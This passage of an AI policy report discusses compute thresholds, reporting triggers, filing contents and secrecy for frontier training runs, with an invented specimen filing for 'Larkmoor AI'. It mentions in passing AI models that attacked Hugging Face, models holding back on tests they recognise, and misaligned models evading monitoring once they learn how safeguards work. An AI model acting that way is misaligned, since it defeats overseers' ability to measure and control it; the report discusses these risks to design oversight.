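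A regulator would need to know which models companies were using to build new ones. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI for this purpose. California's quarterly summaries do not have to include this information, although a federal waiting period would affect the same companies that file them.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping its own regulation for its benefit. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company and a short wait of its own, so a law based on its practices would burden it less than it would burden a competitor starting from nothing.

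The charge of favouring incumbents fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs, which burden small companies most, though a revenue threshold like California's could exempt them. The wait would mostly affect whichever company had just moved furthest ahead, while a rival catching up might not have to wait at all. An incumbent trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for that rule. The administration's own review is at least as open to the charge, because the large companies have read its rules and their smaller competitors have not.

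## Which training runs to report, and at what moments

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them advanced the frontier of AI, yet they are not frontier models under California's law, and the US rule proposed in 2024 would not have covered them either. Officials and lawmakers chose the 10^26 threshold when it seemed certain that better models would need ever more compute.

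### Six possible triggers

A trigger is the number or event that obliges a company to file. SB 53 contains useful tests for choosing one. It directs California's Department of Technology to aim for simple definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

| Trigger | Who can work it out | How early | Easiest way to avoid it | What it misses |
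|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The company; officials can check it against the chips | Before training | Split a run, or leave some computing out of the total | Dangerous models that need little compute |
| Cluster size | The owner; officials can check purchases and power use | Many months before training | Spread the work over smaller sites | Which runs the cluster will host |
| Company spending or size | The company's accountants and auditors | Before training | Move spending to affiliates | Newcomers with small budgets |
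| Forecast capability | Mainly the company | Before training | Predict too little | Abilities that nobody expected |
| Measured capability at a checkpoint | The company, or testers with access | During training | Test rarely or half-heartedly | Abilities that no test covers |
| Start of internal use | The company | Usually after pretraining | Describe the use as testing | Theft or accidents before that date |

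Compute, cluster size and spending meet California's criteria fairly well, but none of them measures danger. Forecasts and test results are closer to what officials want to know, although they rely on evidence that the company controls.

A company that must file only if it forecasts a dangerous model has the same reason to answer "no" as a scientist deciding what is "reasonably anticipated". Officials could at least make a rough forecast of their own. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tests six forecasting methods on past data, including some that need only a model's compute or release date as input. If a company forecast much weaker capabilities than these methods suggest, officials could ask why.

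Basing reporting requirements on measured capability creates different problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law covers only developers whose models have dangerous properties, developers will have a reason not to look for them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, considered capability tests "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expect them to play. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were getting harder to measure.

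Test results are therefore a poor way to decide which companies a law covers, but a reasonable way to decide when a covered company must send a notice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers' safety frameworks already list the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards and specify when the company will test for them. A regulator could start from those lists.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

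Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the standard argument for using a compute threshold. A company knows a model's training compute much earlier than it knows what the model can do, although regulating by capability would be more direct. Large runs also need expensive, visible infrastructure that only a few firms can afford, so a compute threshold spares everyone else the paperwork.

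Compute also used to be a decent guide to capability. Regulators could roughly predict how much a new model would improve by looking at the compute and data used to train it (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

Officials can also check a reported compute figure against chip records. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples completes about 3.5 × 10^24 useful operations a day, so a run of 10^25 operations would take about three days. If the cluster ran for 30 days and its owner reported only that run, officials could ask how the chips were used for the other 27. The owner might truthfully answer that it used them to serve customers or run small experiments. Officials can use chip records to calculate the largest possible run, but not to determine how a company divided the work.

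Belfield acknowledged that his proposals assumed progress would continue to depend heavily on compute. He wrote that they would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly.

### How quickly a threshold erodes

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale and then assumed a simple relationship:

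capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of the same generation share a training method. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

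At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is well under even the EU's threshold. The example cluster would need 29 days to train it today, just under five days in a year and about 19 hours in two years.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The newest Llama generation alone implies a twentyfold gain, and an older one implies fourfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold.

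| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (earlier estimate) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50 times (top of their range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The calculation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. If so, erosion slows as the runs get smaller, and the two-year figures are too low. However, Ho and colleagues' data ended in 2025, before the faster progress of 2026.

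A cluster threshold weakens in the same way. After two years of sixfold annual gains, about 2,800 chips could do in 29 days what once took 100,000. A cluster of that size has less than 3% of the peak speed at which the 2024 rule would have required a report.

Kaplan's disclosure is stronger evidence than any of these estimates because it concerns actual frontier models. backslashN (2026) quotes the passage in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, and notes a later clarification that the totals include post-training. A commenter points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

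That matters in California, where one model above 10^26 operations brings a company under the law. The company's quarterly summaries have to cover only models of that size, so a law like this can leave out most of what the company builds.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had since June recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. He expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

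McCandlish also blamed reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. This is only partly convincing, because a lower compute threshold might not have brought the attack under them. California did say that the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but the law also requires death or injury for most kinds of incident.

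Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many ordinary models as well as the efficient frontier ones, and at a sixfold yearly rate, the threshold would have to move again after about 15 months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. A California Assembly summary of the amendments shows that lawmakers replaced this power with a yearly report of recommendations, so every change now needs a new law.

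### Where a training run begins and ends

A compute threshold also requires a rule for what to count. When lawmakers first proposed such thresholds, pretraining used roughly 99% of a model's training compute. By 2025, observers put post-training at 10–20% and expected it to grow, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, who list several other complications:

- **Restarts.** Large runs often fail and resume from a checkpoint. Suppose a finished model reflects 8 × 10^25 operations, but failures wasted another 3 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26 only if the wasted work counts.
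- **Synthetic data.** Developers use one model to write training material for another, and a law has to specify whether the computing behind that material counts.
- **Inherited discoveries.** A model above the threshold might invent a much more efficient algorithm, which the company then uses to train a powerful successor below it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, creates a harder version of the same problem. A small model might be trained with 5 × 10^24 operations but get much of its ability from a teacher model trained with 2 × 10^26. Counting the teacher's compute might require a small firm that trains on a commercial model's answers to file, but excluding it means some very capable models will go unreported. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculations because this outside compute could distort the results.

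A model can also improve after training ends. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time and computing power. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A training threshold doesn't count the computing power used to run a model.

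These questions can be answered, but each answer gives companies a new way to stay below the threshold, and states that choose different answers could disagree about whether the same model is covered. AI companies could adapt to a threshold as merging companies did after 2001.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law applies to companies directly, covering any that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plan to in the current one. It therefore doesn't have to define a new model or a finished run. It also covers risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

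A company could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice.

New entrants are a more serious problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms, that would cut the cost of matching a given model nearly eightfold a year. If the leader spent $500 million on training, a follower could match the result for about $64 million a year later or $8 million after two years, and so might never spend close to $1 billion.

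Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to such companies, and admit that they have no very good answer for that case. They reply that the leading firms would still pose risks and need supervision. That is true, but a follower could copy a dangerous ability while officials were watching only the leaders.

Legislators can reduce the gap by joining the tests with "or". California joins its compute and revenue tests with "and", so a company below either threshold escapes the duties on internal use. A law that covered any company above a spending or compute threshold would catch a large company that trains efficiently enough to stay under the compute threshold, and a startup with no revenue that trains a very large model. It would still miss a follower that spends little and uses little compute, and no trigger that a company can calculate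 before training seems likely to catch every such follower.

A new California bill would instead require monthly safety reports from the five fastest-moving AI labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A ranking never goes out of date, but somebody has to decide which labs are fastest, and the sixth might be only a few weeks behind the fifth.

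### What officials can know and change at each moment

At the planning stage, a company can still change any part of the plan, such as by dropping risky data, improving security or making the run smaller, but it can only guess at the result. A notice at the start of training adds little beyond an exact date and confirmation that the plan went ahead.

A scheduled checkpoint offers the first real evidence, because officials can compare the training loss with the company's forecast and see the results of quick tests. The company can also pause at that point without losing the work it has saved. A bad result at this stage is more informative than a good one, because reinforcement learning may add a dangerous ability later.

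The checkpoints could also be based on loss. Pachocki has proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measures, and not cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A loss limit doesn't need to be as precise if crossing it requires a lab to send a notice rather than stop training.

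Officials learn more from an unexpected result than from a routine filing, because the result shows that the company's forecast was wrong. Unexpected results can come at any time, so the duty to report them should begin with the first run and last as long as the model exists.

First internal use is the last moment before a model can affect the company's own systems, but the law would have to define "use" broadly. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time, so a notice due only when staff began working with them could have come too late. A better trigger is the first time anyone runs the model with tools or a network connection, for any purpose.

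By the end of training, the company knows most about the model and can change least.

The invented example from the start of the report, in which one run in ten is dangerous, can give rough values for these moments. The table keeps the harm and the cost of stepping in the same, but assumes that over time warnings become more accurate and responses less effective.

| Moment of filing | Dangerous runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Harm a response prevents | Value per run |
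|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 40% | 30% | 80 | 0.1 |
| Checkpoint | 60% | 20% | 70 | 1.8 |
| Just before first internal use | 80% | 10% | 60 | 3.1 |
| End of training | 90% | 5% | 25 | 0.9 |

Different assumptions would move the peak, but a filing has little value if officials either know almost nothing or can change almost nothing.

The plan notice looks nearly worthless here because the table treats each filing separately. Suppose officials without advance notice cannot find testers in time, so that a response just before internal use prevents only 30 units of harm. The value of that later warning then falls from 3.1 to 0.7 units. An early notice that lets officials book testers is therefore worth up to 2.4 units, even if it contains no useful forecast.

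### Fixed dates and events

A company can file reports on fixed dates or when a specified event happens. Officials can tell when a scheduled report is missing, whereas NIH had no way to tell that EcoHealth's notice of an unexpected result was missing. But with quarterly reports, officials learn of an event 45 days later on average and up to three months later, so a 29-day run could start and finish before they hear of it. Monthly reports cut the average delay to about 15 days.

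Event notices are faster, but they depend on the company recognising the event and admitting it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest combining regular reports on new capabilities with a separate disclosure when the company makes a major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious risk. The words "major" and "substantial" would lead to the same arguments that vague wording caused in pathogen research. A short list of events would be easier to apply. It could include starting a run above a stated size, getting a test result above a stated level, and running a model with tools for the first time.

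In each regular report, the company can then confirm that none of the listed events has occurred.

### A company that never stops training

Continuous training is the hardest case for reporting rules based on training runs. Suppose a company finishes a model with 6 × 10^25 operations on 1 January, then updates it every day on 10,000 chips, adding about 3.5 × 10^23 operations daily. Its staff use the model from the first day. On 10 February, an update makes the model much better at breaking into computer systems. The company tests for this ability on the first of each month, so it finds out on 1 March.

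| Rule | What officials would learn about the new ability |
|---|---|
| Notice of passing 10^26 operations | Nothing; they get one notice about size, by late April |
| Notice at the end of training | Nothing, because training does not end |
| Notice of first internal use | Nothing; the notice came in January |
| Quarterly report | The test result, on 31 March |
| Notice within 72 hours of a test result | The test result, by 4 March |
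| Monthly report and 72-hour notice | The test result by 4 March, or a report on 31 March that the company skipped the test |

The combination works best, but it still leaves 19 days between the update and the test, far longer than the three days allowed for filing. A shorter filing deadline would not help, because the company cannot report a result before it runs the test. For continuous training, the rule also has to set how often the company tests.

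It could define that interval by the amount of compute used. A test after every 5 × 10^24 operations would come about every two weeks at this company. If the company used 100,000 chips for the same work, the tests would come every day and a half, and most of them would have to be automated.

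## What the filing should say

Three papers list what AI companies could tell a government, and a form combining their lists would have dozens of questions. Belfield names eight items to share before a training run. Kolt and colleagues propose reports in three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations (steps to reduce risk). Charnock and colleagues ask only about models that companies use internally for AI research and other sensitive work, and they group their questions under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

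Many of the proposed items pass the usefulness test because some answers would change what an official does. Others are useful only if an official can compare them with something else, and a few would only make the filing longer.

| Item | Proposed by | What an official could do with the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Belfield | Book testers | Useful |
| Biological data in the training set | Belfield | Add biology specialists to the tests | Useful |
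| Security measures | Belfield; Kolt and colleagues | Send the cyber agency to check a weak point | Useful |
| Who will test the model, and for how long | Belfield | Ask for more time or add government testers | Useful |
| Dangerous abilities and near misses | Kolt and colleagues | Request more tests or a delay to internal use | Useful |
| How long the model works without supervision, and how much of its work people review | Charnock and colleagues | Ask for closer oversight | Useful |
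| Attempts to fool the company's monitoring | Charnock and colleagues | Inspect the monitoring | Useful |
| Compute, size of the cluster and amount of data | Belfield; Kolt and colleagues | Ask questions if the figures do not fit | In combination |
| Expected capability | Belfield | Compare it with the inputs and later results | In combination |
| Plan for monitoring the run | Belfield | Check later whether the company followed it | In combination |
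| Share of internal computing used by unreleased models | Charnock and colleagues | Ask why it has changed since the last filing | In combination |
| Architecture and training techniques | Kolt and colleagues | Usually nothing | Descriptive |
| Energy source of the cluster | Belfield | Nothing about safety | Descriptive |
| Copies of public technical reports | Kolt and colleagues | Nothing new | Descriptive |
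| Staff policies on using the model | Charnock and colleagues | Little, unless the company also reports breaches | Descriptive |

Expected capability looks like the most important item in the table, but it is only the company's opinion. An official can't tell whether the forecast was careful without something to compare it with.

Whether to include architecture and training techniques is the most debatable choice. Kolt and colleagues argue that nobody can properly understand a model trained on human feedback without detailed information about that feedback. An expert testing the model might well need those details, but an official deciding whether to send the expert would not, so the company could keep them ready and leave them off the form.

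A company can write an excellent staff policy that nobody follows. It is better to ask, as Kolt and colleagues do, when the company's procedures failed or when it decided not to adopt them.

Belfield suggests rating security on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. A company could tell the public only that its security was sufficient and give the government the level and the details. If a company at level 2 expected its next model to be good at hacking, the cyber agency would probably visit it first.

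### Checking the figures against one another

Belfield points out that the run length, compute, dataset size and expected capability in the filing should be consistent with each other. If they are, officials can have more confidence in each of them. If not, officials can ask about the specific mismatch.

Officials can check the first three with the two methods of estimating compute described earlier. If a company plans to train for 60 days on the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples, the hardware-based estimate is 4 × 10^19 operations a second × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 2.1 × 10^26 operations. If the model has 1.5 trillion weights and will process 23 trillion tokens, the design-based estimate is 6 × 1.5 × 10^12 weights × 2.3 × 10^13 tokens, also about 2.1 × 10^26. If the company had reported only 11 trillion tokens, half of the cluster's time would be unexplained. The company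 might be allowing for breakdowns or running a second project, and officials could find out which with one telephone call.

Expected capability is harder to check, because so much of it now comes from post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores seem to be from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If so, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 16.6 points a year. The pretraining figures in a filing for o3 could have looked much like those for GPT-4o.

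The o3 result was part of a wider change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models such as o1 brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured how much this weakens the link between pretraining and capability, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the Epoch score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) the rate for the best open models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

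A regulator can restore part of the cross-check by also asking how much compute post-training will use, which kinds of task it will reward, and whether the new model will learn from another model's outputs. It can also compare each forecast with the company's previous model. Ivanov estimates that a new model should score about seven points higher than a model from a year ago with the same loss, so an official could reasonably question a forecast of no improvement.

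### What a loss record reveals

Once pretraining starts, the company can report the model's loss as well as its plan. OpenAI's post on its loss record gives the loss as "log-perplexity". *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Engineers show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". They do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 40%, its loss would be −ln(0.4), or 0.92.

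According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The company expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

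Officials can use a record like this to estimate when to be ready. At the rate Cotra and colleagues measured for 2022 to early 2026, a company at 0.76 would have needed roughly three years to reach that range. At the rate they measured afterwards, it would need five or six months, and a compute figure would not have shown that the rate had changed.

However, the record does not show what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the improvement should slow once the company has caught up. If AI is instead accelerating the research itself, the improvement may continue or speed up. These explanations call for different responses, so an official would need to ask what changed in early 2026 and then watch the next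 few models.

Loss can also stay nearly flat while models improve greatly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. An official watching only the loss would have missed that progress. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's test text is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

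Companies cannot simply send their usual loss-per-token figures either. Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. If two models have the same total loss of 80 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 0.80 and 0.62, even though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference.

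The regulator should also supply the test text, writing or collecting it after the model's training data ends so that the model cannot have memorised it. A company could still inflate its model's loss on that text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so does terribly on ordinary text. They were considering a limit on training, and a company has less to gain by manipulating a figure that leads only to a notice. A sudden rise in loss would also prompt the regulator to ask why.

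### Predicting dangerous abilities

A model's loss is better evidence of its general ability than of any particular danger. In Ivanov's study, loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in general capability scores. There seems to be no comparable public result for hacking or help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Pachocki says of the abilities he expects next, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them.

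Part of the difficulty is mathematical. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that choosing the model with the lower loss does not always select the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten questions:

- Model A gets nine right, giving each correct answer a probability of 60%. On the tenth it is confidently wrong and gives the correct answer only 1%. Its loss is 0.92.
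- Model B gets eight right, also at 60%. On the other two it gives the correct answer 30% and prefers a wrong one. Its loss is 0.65.

Model B has a much lower loss but makes one more mistake. Similarly, a model could become far better at one dangerous task without much change in its average loss over a large body of text.

METR suggested in a note on 5 December 2026 that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. This might explain why OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while two indexes of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this hypothesis is right, a sharp fall in loss need not bring an equally sharp rise in what a model can do.

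Testing a checkpoint for the dangerous ability itself is more direct, but a raw checkpoint lacks whatever abilities post-training will add. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how large the gap between a raw checkpoint and the finished model can be. A company could narrow it by giving a copy of the checkpoint a few days of trial post-training before testing. The copy would still be weaker than the finished model, but probably a much better guide to it than the raw checkpoint.

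Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of being tested. A low score could then mean that the model recognised the test and held back, so the company should report how it checked for this behaviour along with the score.

### A specimen filing

The filing below is a specimen; the company, Larkmoor AI, and all the figures are invented. Larkmoor sends the plan on 8 February 2027, three weeks before pretraining begins. The plan gives 90% ranges, meaning Larkmoor expects nine in ten results to fall inside them.

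| Field | Larkmoor's entry | Regulator's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Pretraining from 1 March to 30 April; post-training until 15 June | Book testers for early May and for June |
| Pretraining compute | 1.9–2.3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips | Compare with chip records in May |
| Model and data | 1.5 trillion weights, 23 trillion tokens, no biological sequences | Check the multiplication; ask how Larkmoor removed the sequences |
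| Post-training | 4–6 × 10^25 operations, mainly on programming tasks | Plan extra hacking tests |
| Security | RAND level 3, except that staff vetting will finish on 20 March | Have the cyber agency confirm it on 22 March |
| Testers | Six employees; an outside firm for four weeks from 24 May | Ask for the firm to start before internal use |
| Planned internal use | From 20 May by 300 researchers; up to four hours unsupervised; people review 70% of its changes to training code | Ask who checks the other 30%; visit before 20 May |
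| Attachments | Board paper approving the run, chip reservation, internal test plan | Compare with the entries above |
| Responsible officer | Maya Ostrander, head of training, with a direct telephone number | Call her if a report is late or a result is outside its range |

The plan also contains forecasts for two checkpoints, halfway through pretraining and at its end. Larkmoor adds the results as they arrive. Its engineers run the hacking and biology tests on copies of the model that have had two days of trial post-training.

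| Measure | Forecast, 31 March | Result | Forecast, 30 April | Result | Regulator's next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per character on the regulator's text | 0.212–0.220 | 0.216 | 0.200–0.208 | 0.203 | None |
| Hacking exercises completed, out of 50 | 5–10 | 8 | 12–20 | **29** | Call Ostrander that day; send the testers |
| Biology questions answered correctly, out of 200 | 110–130 | 121 | 120–145 | 138 | Keep the June trial with novices |

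Larkmoor finishes the second set of tests on 4 May. Under a 72-hour rule it must report the hacking result by 7 May, which leaves 13 days before the researchers start using the model. The regulator booked testers for early May when it read the plan, so they can repeat the exercises, find out what kind of attack the model has learned and check whether its test environment is secure. If the problem looks serious, the regulator can ask Larkmoor to postpone internal use or, where the law allows, order a delay.

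Loss stayed within its range throughout. A form that asked only for compute and loss would have given officials no reason to call.

The miss does not show that Larkmoor was careless. Even a company with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would have at least one of six results fall outside them 47% of the time, if the results are independent (1 − 0.9^6 = 0.47). The size of the miss should worry officials, because the range for the hacking exercises was eight wide and the result was nine above the top of it. Fining Larkmoor would only lead it to write a wider range next time.

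### Making routine answers harder

After a year or two, lawyers could learn to fill in a form like Larkmoor's with safe phrases, as banks did with living wills. Several features would make that harder, but no AI regulator has used them together, so the support for them comes from reasoning and from other industries.

Scoring the forecasts is the most promising option. Statisticians have a formula for this called the interval score, in which lower is better. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result misses it. Larkmoor's second hacking forecast scores 8 + 20 × 9 = 188, which is very poor. But if Larkmoor made ten forecasts of the same width and missed only that one, its average would be 26. A company that always wrote "0 to 50" would never miss but would average 50.

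Scoring forecasts works badly for the question officials most want answered, which is whether a model will be dangerous. One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If one model in ten turns out to be dangerous, a company that always says 10% averages 0.09, and a company that always says 0% averages 0.10. A handful of training runs is too few to tell the two companies apart. A regulator should therefore score forecasts of test results, which arrive several times in each run, and treat a stated chance of disaster as a starting point for questions.

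The law can require a company to attach papers it wrote for its own use, as the merger form does, which makes it harder to tell officials one thing and the board another. This has some precedent in AI. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, the company gave it "pre-existing internal materials" and answered written and spoken questions. For a training run, the chip reservation and the test plan would probably reveal more than a summary prepared for the regulator.

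A plan also becomes misleading if the company changes it and tells nobody. Belfield wants outsiders to check, after training and again at release, whether a company did what it promised. A duty to report material changes would let them check earlier, if the rule defines "material" with numbers. For Larkmoor, material changes might include compute more than 25% above the top of the range, a two-week change in any date, new biological data, and any use of the model before 20 May. Replacing the responsible officer should also count, because the telephone number in the filing would otherwise soon be out of date.

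Varying some questions from one filing to the next is useful because a company can prepare one polished answer to a question it receives every quarter. If the regulator instead chooses five questions from a published list of 60, the company has to know the answers to all of them but write only five. Any particular question has an 8% chance of appearing in one filing and about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in 12 filings. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and unpredictable questions may have a similar effect.

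The list would need to be replaced regularly. Two of the benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues recommend for measuring progress in AI research may already be too easy for the best models, and Kinniment and colleagues have found such abilities increasingly hard to measure. Written questions also have limits. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, which a form would have missed if the company did not know about them.

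As with suspicious activity reports, a large fine for leaving something out encourages companies to report everything. The fine should apply only to omitting facts the company certainly has, such as a test result, a date, a change of plan, or an incident. A company should not be liable for failing to imagine a danger. If the form asks about dangers, it could ask companies to rank only the three most serious, which would prevent them from listing everything they can think of.

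### Wider ranges and thinner files

Companies could respond by making their forecasts vaguer. The interval score discourages very wide ranges, but only if the company cares about its score. A regulator could make it care by asking fewer questions of companies with good records and visiting those with poor ones more often. It could also compare the ranges in the filing with those in the attached documents. If Larkmoor's engineers had told the board to expect between 12 and 20 hacking exercises and the filing said "0 to 50", the responsible officer would have to explain the difference.

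A company might also design its tests so that the results fall inside the range, for instance by giving the model less time or fewer tools. Scoring makes this more likely because it gives the company a reason to want a particular result. The regulator would need to run a few of the tests itself on the same checkpoint and compare the results. It could pick them at random, so that even if it checked only three tests out of 30, the company couldn't predict which three.

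The objection to attaching internal documents is more serious. Staff who know that officials will read their memos may discuss the worrying parts by phone or stop writing them down, which would hurt the company's own safety work as well as the regulator's. Merger filings suggest that this effect has limits, since companies have known for decades that the agencies will read their deal documents and still produce them. A board about to approve a very expensive training run will also want a written record.

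Much of the best evidence does not depend on anyone's candour, because computers record the loss, the chips in use and the result of each automated test during the run. A law could require companies to keep these logs and attach them first, and ask for memos only about major decisions, such as starting a run or continuing after a bad result. Some frank opinions would probably still disappear from the written record, but the regulator could question the engineers in person.

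Under the principle of reciprocity that Kolt and colleagues suggest, only developers that contribute information would receive what others report about risks, harms and mitigations. Details of models and training would go only to governments. A company whose model had just completed 29 hacking exercises might want to know whether a competitor had seen the same thing, which would give it a reason to file a useful report. But unless somebody judged the quality of reports, the company could file a weak one and still receive everyone else's.

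## Who reads the filings: secrecy, staff and evaluators inside companies

Larkmoor AI, the invented company in the specimen filing, told its regulator that it would still be vetting staff almost three weeks into its training run. An official needs that fact to send the cyber agency at the right time. A foreign intelligence service would want it too, because an agent might find it easier to get inside the company before the vetting finished. Much of the information that makes a filing useful also makes it worth stealing, so the company takes a risk by filing, with no benefit if nobody in the government is competent to read what it sends.

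### Who might exploit a filing

Rivals have the most obvious interest in the filings. Charnock and colleagues note that details of a company's models and computing could reveal its research strategy, or give away a new pretraining run well before release. They also worry that competitors might feel compelled to follow if they learned that a company had moved much of its computing to internal AI research. Such a leak could speed up the work that the regulator was trying to monitor.

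A share trader could profit from the date of a launch or the news of a failed run. Spies and criminals would look for security gaps, and a high score on a hacking test would show them which model to steal. Charnock and colleagues add misaligned models to the list, because a model that learned how its safeguards worked could evade them. AI agents can often read a company's internal documents, so the company should store its description of the monitoring where the monitored model cannot open it.

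The government could misuse the filings it reads. It buys AI models, runs hacking operations and has disputes with companies over matters unrelated to safety. BIS openly expected to use its 2024 reports for defence planning. An official could also use an embarrassing test result as leverage in a contract negotiation.

These secrets do not all last equally long, which affects how a regulator should store them.

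| Entry in the filing | Likely misuse | When the danger mostly ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Rivals copy them | When rivals discover them, perhaps years later |
| Dates | Rivals time their own launches; traders buy or sell shares | At launch |
| Cluster location | Saboteurs choose a target | When the company moves the run or the model elsewhere |
| Security gaps | Thieves use them | When the company closes them |
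| Dangerous test results | Attackers learn which model to steal or misuse | When effective safeguards exist |

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some facts to regulators at once and publishing them after a short delay. Companies could also publish ratios instead of totals. Reporting that internal use took 1.4 times as much computing as in the previous quarter would show a trend without revealing the size of the cluster.

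### Ways to protect it

The usual protection is an exemption from public records requests, which both US merger filings and California's summaries have. It keeps a competitor's lawyer from obtaining the file through such a request but doesn't protect it from a hacker or a careless official.

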